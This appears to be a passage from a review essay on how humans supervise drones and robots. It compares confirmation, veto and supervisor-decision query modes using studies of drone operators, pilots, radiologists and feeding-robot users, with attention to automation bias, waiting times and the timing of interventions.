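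Confirmation does not reliably prevent such mistakes either. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a 2006 study by R. D. Dunlap, in which operators approved or rejected attack plans proposed by armed drones. The proposals were usually right, and the operators got used to accepting them. With more automation, the drones destroyed more objects that were not targets.

How much these mistakes affect the ranking depends on the scoring. In the MIT experiment, participants lost 45 points before scaling for hitting a withdrawn target, as many as they earned for an average target. Someone who made this mistake but did everything else perfectly would still have finished with around 950 out of 1,000.

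Suppose, with invented numbers, that veto averages 800 points per mission and another mode averages 700, before any penalty for wrong strikes. Veto leads to a wrong strike in one mission in ten, and the other mode in one in 20. Veto is then better unless the penalty for a wrong strike is more than 2,000 points, twice the value of a perfect mission. That penalty may be too high if the wrong target is an abandoned radar station, but it is far too low if the target is a group of friendly soldiers.

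### Why drones wait, and how many a person can supervise

Mitchell and colleagues divide the time a drone spends waiting for a person into three parts. Suppose a rescue robot gets stuck on a step at noon while its supervisor is helping another robot. The supervisor finishes at 12:02 but doesn't notice the stuck robot until 12:06, and then takes a minute to free it. The robot has waited two minutes in the queue, four because of lost awareness and one for the interaction.

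| Kind of waiting | Average per session | Share in calm session | Share in busy session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 82 s | 32% | 17% |
| Queue | 35 s | 5% | 11% |
| Lost awareness | 264 s | 63% | 72% |

The largest share of the drones' waiting time came from lost awareness, meaning that the participant had not noticed a drone needed help. Participants with more of this waiting time scored much lower (a correlation of −0.89), but part of that link comes from the method, because each missed target added 30 seconds of waiting and also lost the participant the points for that target. The researchers also classified waiting as lost awareness whenever it fitted neither of the other categories, which may have inflated its share.

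Waiting times also make veto look better than it is. If a supervisor overlooks a confirmation query, the drone waits and the delay is counted, but if they overlook a veto query, the drone acts on time and no delay is counted, even though nobody has checked the decision. In the MIT experiment, a strike on a withdrawn target counted only for the time the drone spent arming and firing, about ten seconds, while failing to hit a valid target counted for 30 seconds.

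The finding that the veto group best understood the current situation is doubtful, because the measurements of awareness are uncertain. The researchers tested awareness with the commander's questions but found that the answers did not agree with their own ratings of each session. The 2005 report therefore relies on the ratings, which partly depend on the same waiting times and missed targets. In the article on scheduling strategies, Cummings and Mitchell give the same p-values but attribute them to the questions.

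Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the waiting times to the usual estimate of fan-out:

time a robot can work alone / (interaction time + queue time + time unnoticed) + 1.

They count waiting during an interaction as part of interaction time. If a robot can work alone for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the estimate without waiting is 8/2 + 1, or five robots. If each robot also waits half a minute in the queue and goes unnoticed for two and a half minutes, the estimate falls to 8/5 + 1, or 2.6.

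The best remedy depends on which kind of waiting is longest. In this example, halving the interaction time would raise the number from 2.6 to 3.0, while an alarm that made the supervisor notice every stopped robot immediately would raise it to 4.2. Queues are harder to remove because they get longer with every added robot.

For the busy session, including waiting times lowered the estimates of how many drones one person could supervise by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the kind of support. The reduction for veto was 36 per cent. This figure compares the veto estimates with and without waiting times, not veto with another mode. Cummings and Mitchell describe the result as an upper limit for similar, independent vehicles.

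Mitchell and colleagues argue that more autonomy cannot remove this limit, because a supervisor always has to keep up with events. Alarms can raise the limit, however. In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (2007), Goodrich, McLain and colleagues had 16 people guide a simulated robot through a maze while doing sums. Participants either steered the robot or gave it a series of points to drive to by itself. Without an alarm, they were slower to deal with a stopped robot if it had been driving itself. An alarm consisting of a sound and a flashing icon eliminated this difference.

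An alarm works only if the software detects the problem and the person responds correctly. In the MIT experiment, people fired on withdrawn targets despite an audible alert. Getting people to notice a robot that has stopped may be easier than getting them to stop one that is working normally on outdated orders.

Overload also affects which robots get attention. In the busy MIT sessions, one participant concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six targets. This compares only two people, but concentrating on a few robots, the strategy that worked better here, is riskier with veto queries because the neglected robots carry on unsupervised.

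Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed much worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. If each query takes two minutes, this limit allows 21 queries an hour. The simulated operator in Raeissi and Farinelli's study of robotic boats was busy about 93 per cent of the time. A real person would probably have made more mistakes under that workload.

The review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues lists the largest number of vehicles that one person handled acceptably in each of nine studies. The number was four in Ruff's and Dunlap's experiments, five in the MIT work, and 12, the highest, for people redirecting cruise missiles in flight. The reviewers classify the missile system as confirmation for mission decisions, but its navigation was fully automatic. The number of other tasks left to the person may therefore matter more than whether the system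 waits for an answer. The comparison is rough because the reviewers assigned the levels of automation afterwards and the tasks differed a lot.

### Why the experiments rank the modes differently

The main reason is that the experiments compared veto with different modes. Ruff compared it with confirmation for the same kind of decision. Mitchell and colleagues left confirmation out because they considered it similar to the modes they tested, and Cummings and Mitchell later treated the collaborative mode as the nearest equivalent to confirmation. But the collaborative software never requested permission to fire. In a real confirmation mode, each drone would have proposed a strike and waited for one click. The experiment can't show whether such a mode would have done better or worse than veto.

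Time pressure also favoured veto in the MIT experiment. The target was lost after the 30 seconds, so a drone that waited for a busy person risked losing all the points for it. In terms of the earlier loss calculation, the penalty for waiting was close to zero until the deadline and then jumped. Confirmation has less of a disadvantage where a late answer is still useful, as it often is in a search.

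The software's mistakes were different too. In one of Ruff's groups, 5 per cent of suggestions were wrong from the start, so people had a reason to check each one. The MIT software followed its rules correctly but did not account for messages that withdrew a target. Most of its actions needed no checking, but the supervisor had to remember the few exceptions.

Even the names of the modes can be misleading. *The Effect of Level of Automation and Operator-to-Vehicle Ratio on Operator Workload* (Wasson) defines management by consent as the operator selecting the task and management by exception as the computer selecting it. By that definition, management by consent could include a supervisor decision. *Effects of System Automation Management Strategies and Multi-mission Operator-to-vehicle Ratio* (Liu, Wasson and Vincenzi, 2009) also studied how such strategies affect performance with different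 numbers of drones. A reviewer combining such studies has to check what the software pre-selected and what happened if the operator did not respond.

Two systems with the same name and timer can also differ in whether the supervisor can approve an action early. Ruff's participants could do so, but the veto scheme of Petersen and von Stryk does not allow it. If an experiment found no difference between confirmation and veto with early approval, that result might not hold for veto without it.

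### When the automation fails

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments from several fields. More automation clearly improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload as long as the software worked properly. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and had lower situation awareness.

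These drawbacks were most likely to appear when software went from analysing information to selecting an action. Software only analyses information in supervisor decision, but it selects an action in both confirmation and veto. Moving from supervisor decision to confirmation may therefore be riskier than moving from confirmation to veto. This is an inference, since the 18 experiments did not test query modes.

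The MIT results only partly fit that idea. The timeline group got a clear display and no suggestions, and Mitchell and colleagues consider this the only kind of support without a major drawback. The group had moderate scores and one of the lowest workloads, and it tied with the collaborative group for the fewest strikes on wrong targets. But the collaborative group did get suggestions, and the manual group, which got none, hit the most wrong targets.

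The meta-analysis also shows why an average score can hide the main risk. If the software fails in one mission in 100, a mode that helps a little in the other 99 will usually have the better average, even if it does worse in the one that fails, which is largely what the supervisor is there for. A fair comparison would report performance in routine operation and during failures separately, so that the people responsible for the system can decide how much each should count.

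### How large a better experiment would have to be

With three people in a group, one unusually good or bad participant can change the ranking. Ruff's 2002 experiment reduced this problem by having each person try all three modes, but its two reliability groups were still small. If software is right 95 per cent of the time, 40 suggestions contain only two mistakes on average, so one lucky catch greatly changes a person's detection rate.

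Comparing rare errors takes far more data than comparing scores. If supervisors let through 20 per cent of wrong strikes under veto and 10 per cent under confirmation, researchers would need about 200 opportunities for error in each mode to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The MIT groups had about 15 opportunities each. With five opportunities per person, the experiment would need somewhat more than 40 people per mode, because one person's mistakes are not independent. If the true rates were 2 and 1 per cent, it would need about 2,300 opportunities per mode.

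Mitchell and colleagues note that their participants were not experts and that more training could change the results considerably, especially for lost awareness. Training could reduce the advantage of veto if experts rarely miss a deadline, or increase it if experts keep better track of what the software is about to do.

The MIT simulation ran about four times faster than a real mission, to fit several hours of events into 30 minutes. This made it a good test of overload but a poor test of boredom. Real supervisors may watch for hours without seeing a query that needs correcting. Someone who has seen 2,000 correct suggestions over several months may check the next one much less carefully than a student who has seen 30 in an afternoon.

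## Experiments on showing an answer before the human decides

Supervisor decision and confirmation differ mainly in whether the robot has already selected an answer. The drone experiments did not isolate the effect of that selection on the supervisor's judgment. Experiments with pilots, doctors and online workers come closer to doing so, although they did not involve robots.

### Pilots and management by consent

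Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied confirmation in the cockpit. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them clearances (instructions). The pilots had to judge what the aircraft's automation proposed to do and stop it if necessary. Each descent contained a different conflict to find.

*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), an earlier paper from the same project, distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is at fault, as when the pilot is told to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or does the job in an unexpected way.

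Pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) describes how some flight computers delete the altitude limits stored for the descent when a pilot enters a new landing runway. They do this because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, but if the new runway is parallel to the old one, the air traffic controller still expects the aircraft to keep to those limits. A pilot who checks the runway will find it entered correctly and may never look at the limits. Similarly, a supervisor might approve "drive closer" without realising that the robot will also skip the room it was about to search.

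Olson reports that nearly 25 per cent of the pilots who opened the computer page with the necessary information still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Olson and Sarter attribute the problem partly to poor feedback from the automation and partly to pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do, which meant they did not know what to check. The experiment also compared text with graphic displays.

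Trust also mattered. In the doctoral thesis behind this work, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that pilots detected fewer conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control but also, less expectedly, if they had low trust in the automation.

These results show that a person's consent can be uninformed, but not that the proposal caused the misses, because no group of pilots had to work out the right action without a proposal. The pilots also met a conflict on every descent, which may have made them more watchful than on an ordinary flight.

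### Three ways a suggestion can change an answer

Suppose the rescue robot labels a heating pipe as a victim and the supervisor approves. The supervisor may have seen the label first and let it influence how they interpreted the picture, which psychologists call anchoring. They may have doubted the label but kept it because changing it took effort, which is a default effect. Or they may have stopped examining the picture once they had an answer, which is reduced search. Each cause needs a different remedy.

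An experimenter can isolate anchoring by showing everyone the same suggestion and varying only the timing. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people estimated quantities and saw a misleading number either before or after some background information. For a true value of 100 and a misleading number of 200, the average results correspond to estimates of about 149 when the number came first and 132 when it came last. The reported effect size doesn't match the averages and their spread, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

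*First Impressions* (2026) found a similar pattern with product ratings. An AI summary influenced people more if they saw it before the user reviews than after them. The reviews had the same influence in either position.

To isolate a default effect, an experimenter could tell every supervisor the robot's opinion but preselect the matching answer for only half of them. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a related factor, the effort of disagreeing. In the experiment, 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of company emissions. Some workers could reject a figure with one click, while others also had to type the correct one.

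Those who had to type rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. The extra effort made them more likely to accept a figure but no less accurate overall (68 per cent, against 66 for the others). This tendency to accept could still be dangerous when a rescue robot proposes discarding a sighting, because wrongly accepting the proposal does far more harm than wrongly rejecting it. Changing the answer should take no more clicks than accepting it.

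Eye tracking can show when people search an image less. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examine 60 cases, first alone and then, six weeks later, with AI prompts that marked suspicious areas. The median share of AI-missed cancers that readers found fell from 71 to 39 per cent. On these images, the number of points they looked at per second fell from 0.47 to 0.44.

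That is a drop of only about 6 per cent, which seems too small to explain why they missed so many more cancers. Some readers may have looked at the right spot and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, like the pilots who opened the right page and still missed the error. Telling supervisors to look longer may therefore not be enough.

### Answering before or after the machine

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether the timing of an AI's opinion affected the judgments of 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's opinion with the image. The other eight had to answer first, and could then look at the AI's opinion and change their answers.

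The AI gave each finding a confidence score, and a red triangle flagged every score of 60 per cent or more. When the AI flagged something, radiologists who saw its opinion from the start agreed with it 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who gave their own answer first.

The flags allow a more precise test, because a finding scored 59 per cent is almost the same as one scored 61 per cent, except that only the second has a triangle.

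| AI confidence | Identified by those who saw the AI immediately | Identified by those who answered first |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59% (no flag) | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% (flag) | 48% | 40% |

Fogliato and colleagues estimate that the jump at the threshold was 24 percentage points for people who saw the AI's output immediately and 11 for those who answered first. The second group had seen no flags when they answered and rarely changed anything later, so most of their jump probably reflects real differences between the findings. The 13-point gap is therefore a better estimate of the flag's effect. Both groups could eventually see the exact score, so showing a probability next to a verdict does not stop the verdict from influencing people.

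The radiologists' overall accuracy was almost the same in both groups, at 91 and 90 per cent, but this figure says little. Only 7 per cent of the possible findings were present, so someone who always answered "absent" would have been right 93 per cent of the time. The more useful comparison concerns the findings on which experts tend to agree, separated by whether the AI was right:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
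|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI immediately | 96% correct | 62% correct |
| Answered first | 94% correct | 66% correct |

When people see the AI's opinion immediately, their accuracy rises by two points if the AI is right and falls by four if it is wrong. Taken at face value, showing the opinion immediately improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. The differences are about as large as their margins of error, so the exact threshold is uncertain, but the calculation shows why an accurate AI can make anchoring worthwhile on average.

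Fogliato and colleagues did not expect the radiologists who answered first to make so little use of the AI. These radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5 per cent of those on which they and the AI disagreed. They found the AI useful for 17 per cent of the images, compared with 36 per cent in the other group. Both groups took about three minutes per image on average.

Earlier studies of having people answer before seeing the machine's advice also had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen in which answering first slightly improved predictions, one by Buçinca and others in which it reduced reliance on wrong advice, and one of their own that found no effect.

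Later experiments give more reason to think that people can use a second opinion well. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians did best when they received the AI's advice after making their own diagnosis, less well when they received it with the patient's information, and worst without it. Those who had diagnosed first processed the patient's information more thoroughly, were better at telling right advice from wrong, and engaged with the AI's reasoning. The radiologists had only a score and a flag, which may be why they so rarely changed their minds.

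*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) did not find the same advantage. In this study, 70 American physicians worked on difficult written cases with a language model. Those who saw the model's analysis first scored 85 per cent, and those who answered first scored 82 per cent after revising, a difference that was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points.

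Unlike the radiologists, the physicians who answered first used the second opinion. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The model also compared the two opinions and commented on where they differed, which gave the physicians points they could dispute.

Seeing the human's answer first can also anchor the machine. Everett and colleagues instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but the conversations suggested that it didn't always do so. A robot that receives the supervisor's answer before computing its own may just agree, and the supervisor would mistake this for independent confirmation. The software should lock in the robot's answer first and hide it until the supervisor has replied.

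Case difficulty may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *The Devil's Advocate* tested showing the AI's answer either before or after 30 experienced physiatrists (rehabilitation doctors) gave their own diagnoses of swallowing disorders from video. Having the doctors answer first helped in cases of medium difficulty but could make results worse in hard ones. The proposed explanation is that experts resist being contradicted after they have answered because it threatens their professional identity. In simpler cases, showing the AI's answer immediately risked automation bias.

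Confidence has a similar effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which 27 people had first given a different answer from the AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale reduced the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42 per cent, after accounting for whether the person and the AI were right. Someone who would switch half the time at one level of confidence would switch about 37 per cent of the time one point higher. Asking people to answer first therefore protects them from the AI's mistakes, but it may also lead them to keep a wrong answer when the AI is right.

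### How often people catch a wrong suggestion

The earlier loss calculation assumed that a supervisor who confirms the robot's answers catches 70 per cent of its mistakes. Experiments have found rates far above and far below that.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of cancer suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

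These are the most striking numbers on automation bias, but they compare bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* partly fills this gap with a study in which nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. False alarms strongly influenced the inexperienced readers but had no effect on the very experienced ones. However, there were only about three readers at each level of experience, so one careful person could account for much of the difference.

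The table shows how often people gave the right answer when the machine's was wrong.

| Task | People | With the wrong suggestion | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | – |
| Rating mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | Very experienced radiologists | 46% | – |
| Finding cancers the AI missed (Taib and colleagues) | Screening readers | 39% | 71% |
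| Dismissing false aneurysms | Inexperienced readers | 23% | 63% |
| Dismissing false aneurysms | Very experienced readers | 63% | 63% |
| Spotting misspelt or invented figures (Beck and colleagues) | Online workers | 82% | – |
| Spotting figures that broke the reporting rules (Beck and colleagues) | Online workers | 31% | – |

The last two rows come from the same people using the same screen. They usually noticed a figure with two digits swapped, because the correct figure was in the table in front of them, but they had to understand the reporting rules to notice a figure that broke them.

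In the earlier example, supervisor decision had an expected loss of 8 and a robot acting alone had 10. If a confirming supervisor caught 82 per cent of the robot's mistakes, confirmation would have a loss of 5.8 and be the best mode. At 31 per cent, its loss would be 10.9, which is worse than letting the robot act alone. The best mode can therefore depend on what kind of mistake the robot makes. Confirmation works better when the supervisor can see the mistake in the picture, such as a victim label on an obvious pipe, than when spotting it requires knowing how the thermal camera behaves near hot walls.

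Even incorrect prompts can help if they draw attention to something people can judge for themselves. A false alarm, unlike a miss, gives the reader a specific place to check. In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers cleared 39 per cent of the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, up from 21 per cent when they worked alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy breast that six of the ten readers had marked as suspicious when working alone. Only two did so with the AI's false alarms on the screen. Every reader worked alone first and with the AI second, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

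Prompts can shorten or lengthen reading time. Readers in that study took 25 seconds for a case with no prompts and 34 seconds for one with four or more. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes another mammography study, by Jessie Gommers and colleagues, in which 12 radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. Hall (2025) reports that they also became better at separating cancers from healthy cases, by 4 per cent on a standard measure, with no difference in reading time. Looking less at the rest of the image is an advantage if the AI flags the right places, but it becomes a danger when the AI misses one.

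In the study by Everett and colleagues, physicians scored 75 per cent before they saw the model's opinion, seven to ten points below the physicians who had its help. The model alone did at least as well as either group. A designer who hides a good machine's answer to avoid biasing the supervisor may therefore cause the supervisor to make more mistakes.

### Other remedies for uncritical approval

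Having people answer first is the best-tested remedy, but it turns every confirmation query into a supervisor decision followed by a comparison. Using it only for serious or uncertain decisions would require less work.

Another option is to show the machine's answer only when people ask for it, or after a delay. Fogliato and colleagues report that such measures improved performance and reduced reliance on AI in earlier studies, but slowed decisions. They also cite evidence that these measures reduced people's trust in AI assistants and their willingness to work with them. A supervisor with six queries waiting would have little patience for the delay.

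Showing alternatives should make it easier to reject a bad suggestion, and Petersen and von Stryk's confirmation mode already shows them. The language model used by Everett and colleagues listed five possible diagnoses, instead of the three the task asked for, to broaden the physicians' thinking. Physicians in both groups received this longer list, so the trial can't show how much the alternatives contributed. An unranked list would at least avoid presenting one answer as the obvious choice, but the query would then no longer be a confirmation.

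Planting known errors can keep people alert and measure how well they check. Airport security software does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Even 20 planted errors give a rough estimate. If supervisors rejected 14 of them, their true detection rate would probably be between 48 and 85 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that mistakes keep people attentive. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. But when Beck and colleagues made the first three of ten figures wrong, people checked the remaining seven no better than people who started with three correct figures. A few early mistakes are apparently not enough, perhaps because people who overlook a mistake learn nothing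 from it. A supervisor who approves a planted mistake should therefore hear about it immediately.

If a robot is right 95 per cent of the time, adding five planted errors to every 100 real queries doubles the number of wrong proposals and takes about 5 per cent more of the supervisor's time. The software must also intercept the supervisor's answers to these planted errors, so that nobody sends rescuers to an invented victim. Even this small amount of extra time may be too much during a real rescue, so planted errors would fit better into training or quiet periods.

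Bonuses and warnings have had little success. In the study by Beck and colleagues, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of the workers had no meaningful effect, although it was only 75 pence. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Dratsch has suggested making users feel accountable for their own decisions, teaching them how the system reasons and, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), showing the probability of each output. The jump at the 60 per cent threshold suggests that showing probabilities will not be enough by itself.

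Who does the checking may matter more than any of this. Beck and colleagues asked some of the workers about their attitudes to AI a week beforehand. Sceptics were more accurate because they overlooked fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. Choosing supervisors for their scepticism would be premature, because this finding is a correlation and the pilots who distrusted their automation detected fewer conflicts.

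Training may be a more practical way to reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US military academy West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias, but they also differed from the public in many other ways, so training may not explain the result. Both groups answered before seeing the advice, so the study does not show how cadets would respond to a pre-selected target.

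### From X-rays and cockpits to robots

Recognising a victim in a thermal image is a lot like reading a mammogram. In both, the target is rare, the image is often ambiguous, and the human has to judge the machine's label. The influence of labels on people should therefore carry over to robots, especially since it appears across such different tasks and people.

The size of the effect probably won't carry over from these experiments to practice. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main part of the Dratsch experiment were wrong, and they didn't come from a real AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the experiment's figures directly to practice. Taib and colleagues also deliberately included many cases that the AI had got wrong. With a more accurate machine, people would see fewer wrong suggestions, but they might catch a smaller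 share of them.

Supervisors also work under conditions that the image studies left out. The veterinary radiologists spent about three minutes on each X-ray and had no robots waiting for their decisions. Beck and colleagues cite evidence that anchoring increases when people have little time, and time pressure clearly hurt the pilots' performance. The radiologists also had a median of nine years' experience, whereas a rescue service may use its robots a few times a year, so its supervisors could be closer to the inexperienced readers who followed most wrong suggestions.

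The radiologists also had only still images, whereas a supervisor who has doubts about a warm shape can have the robot drive closer. This could reduce the harm from a wrong label, as long as the supervisor is doubtful enough to do it. Live ultrasound would be a closer comparison because the examiner moves the probe to choose what to look at, but *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that nobody has yet run a comparable test there with deliberately wrong suggestions.

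The cockpit experiment is more relevant to decisions about movement. When a supervisor approves a crossing, the robot still has to choose a path, a speed and what to do if it slips. As with the runway change, the supervisor may agree with the goal and overlook a bad detail in the robot's plan. A query that shows the planned path and highlights anything the robot will do beyond the supervisor's request would address the kind of conflict the pilots were most likely to miss.

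Supervisors may be more careful when a life is at stake. For findings that needed urgent treatment, radiologists who saw the AI's flag immediately agreed with it 67 per cent of the time, barely more than the 65 per cent for those who had answered first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76 and 65 per cent. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing their results, and with so few radiologists the difference could be due to chance. If the pattern holds for robot supervisors, pre-selected answers would do less harm in queries about victims than in routine ones.

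## What pilots, controllers and robot users say

Airline pilots say they want automation that waits for their consent, although the pilots in Olson and Sarter's cockpit experiment often consented to bad proposals. Surveys and interviews can show which query modes people will accept and what they find tiring or unsettling. They don't reliably measure how many wrong answers people catch, because people can't report mistakes they didn't notice.

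### Airline pilots

In 1998, before that experiment, Olson and Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots about three automation strategies: management by consent (confirmation), management by exception (veto) and full automation. *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences* reports that the pilots strongly preferred confirmation and most often gave control as the reason.

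Their preference shifted towards veto when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was less critical. This partly agrees with the earlier loss calculation, in which a check is worth less when delay does a lot of harm or a mistake does little. But a busy pilot is also worse at checking, and one with no time to examine a proposal before approving it will probably not examine it before a veto window closes either. Switching to veto then keeps the aircraft from waiting for the pilot, but the proposal still goes unchecked.

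Automation had surprised 78.2 per cent of the pilots at some point. This figure doesn't show how often they were surprised, since a pilot surprised once in 20 years counts the same as one surprised every month. Many pilots also said that overriding the automation was too easy, too difficult, or both. A robot's controls could have both faults if a careless tap cancels a victim report but stopping the robot on the rubble means going through three menus. These complaints may help a designer more than a general preference for one mode, because they show which controls need changing.

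The survey is also old, and pilots who trained on later automation might answer differently.

### Intervening too early or too late

Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied management by exception in air traffic control. Under proposals from the 1990s, aircraft would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from each other, and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. This is looser than a veto query because no aircraft sends the controller a proposal with a timer, so the controller has to notice the problem before stepping in.

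No such system existed, so Dekker and Woods invented incidents that might happen in one. For the incident they describe in most detail, four working controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher gathered around a picture of a future radar screen, with mock handbook pages setting out the new rules. In the scenario, an aircraft near two crossing streams of traffic had lost its radio. It had last reported that it was at 33,000 feet and starting to climb, but then its altitude reporting had failed too. Nobody knew whether it would continue to its home base or land at the nearest suitable airport.

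The group considered several ways to intervene and found a problem with each.

| Proposal | Objection |
|---|---|
| Take control of all incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart | The controller would suddenly have too many aircraft to direct, perhaps with twice the spacing they needed |
| Have every aircraft announce its manoeuvres beforehand | The messages would swamp a controller who was handling an emergency |
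| Take control of only the first few aircraft | Nobody would know what the aircraft behind them would do, and the controller might steer aircraft together |
| Warn the incoming aircraft | The controller couldn't tell them where the silent aircraft was going |

Eventually one controller asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?" Another suggested that the incoming pilots would see the silent aircraft better on their own collision-avoidance displays, although the failure might have affected those too.

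Dekker and Woods say controllers face a double bind in deciding when to intervene. A controller who intervenes early doesn't yet know which aircraft are in danger, so has to restrict many of them because of a problem that may never develop. By the time the danger is clear, the controller may have time to give detailed instructions to only a few aircraft, and has to take over while the situation is getting worse, when time spent working out what is happening leaves less time to fix it.

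Experience may not help people much in judging when to intervene. A close call makes controllers intervene earlier next time, but if nothing then goes wrong, they can't tell whether the intervention was necessary. They may gradually go back to waiting longer, until they have another close call. Similarly, a supervisor who vetoes a crossing never learns whether the robot would have made it.

The study shows what experienced people expect to go wrong, not how often it would. The participants had no strict time limit and the radar picture did not move by itself, so nobody intervened too late. Dekker and Woods report the same pattern in their other incidents, which included thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure. They didn't test aircraft that asked for consent, so the study does not show that confirmation would have worked better. With that many aircraft, confirmation might have overloaded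 the controllers too.

### What this means for a veto window

A longer veto window does not always prevent a late veto. In the earlier example, the robot starts across the rubble ten seconds after its query and reaches a drop 15 seconds later. Suppose it starts to slip 20 seconds after the query, and the supervisor needs six seconds to notice, understand the problem and object. The objection arrives 26 seconds after the query, one second too late. Extending the window from 30 seconds to 60 would not help, because the robot reaches the drop before either window closes.

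A longer execution delay would not help either, because the robot doesn't slip until it is on the rubble. The supervisor has only the five seconds between the first sign of trouble and the drop. If the robot drove at half the speed, they would have ten seconds, four more than they need to stop it. The robot could also stop when it starts to slip and send a confirmation query.

The case of the warm shape is different because the supervisor can see the pictures before the robot acts. A longer delay gives the supervisor more time to study them. There may be no reason to keep the window open after the robot has acted, unless new evidence could arrive.

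A designer therefore needs to know when the evidence will appear, how long a person needs to respond to it, and when the action becomes hard to reverse. If the evidence appears too late for a response, the supervisor can judge only the plan. Confirmation is then safer than a veto, since the robot at least can't start until someone replies.

An alarm has a similar problem with timing. If it sounds when the robot tilts five degrees, it will go off at every large stone, but if it sounds at 30 degrees, the robot may already be tipping over. Dekker and Woods recommend that the machine instead keep showing how much difficulty it is having, so that a person can ask questions and step in before it reaches its limit. On the rubble, the supervisor could watch the slipping increase. Dekker and Woods did not test this idea, and someone supervising a dozen robots could not watch a display for each.

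### People fed by a robot arm

When a robot helps a person who can't lift a fork, it acts on that person's body. Their preferences therefore deserve more weight than those of a rescue supervisor, whose choice of query mode mostly affects other people.

Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, tested a feeding robot with ten people with mobility impairments and showed videos of it to eight more. In the version with the least autonomy, the user chose a piece of fruit and the robot asked for three supervisor decisions: whether to pick it up with the fork upright or tilted, which of two ways to bring it to the mouth, and when. Other versions automated one of these three steps.

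The participants showed no significant preference between these versions. They agreed that answering all the questions took more effort than full autonomy, but automating a single step did not noticeably reduce that effort. With ten people, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Its design also favoured asking the user, because the researchers had tuned the robot so that the user's choices would succeed, but had put deliberate errors in some of the automated trials.

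Individual users disagreed. One disliked going "step by step" and wanted to give a single command. Another generally preferred autonomy but suggested that the robot ask what to do after a failure. That would work well if the robot dropped a strawberry, but it would be too late if the fork had already hit someone's face. On average, participants said they would accept failed pick-ups about 30 per cent of the time and errors in bringing food to the mouth about 25 per cent of the time. These errors were mild, and the robot corrected each one after a single attempt.

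One of the deliberate errors was a five-second pause before the robot approached the user's open mouth, and none of the participants noticed it. A short delay before a robot acts might therefore bother people less than designers fear, at least when the robot takes about a minute and a half per bite.

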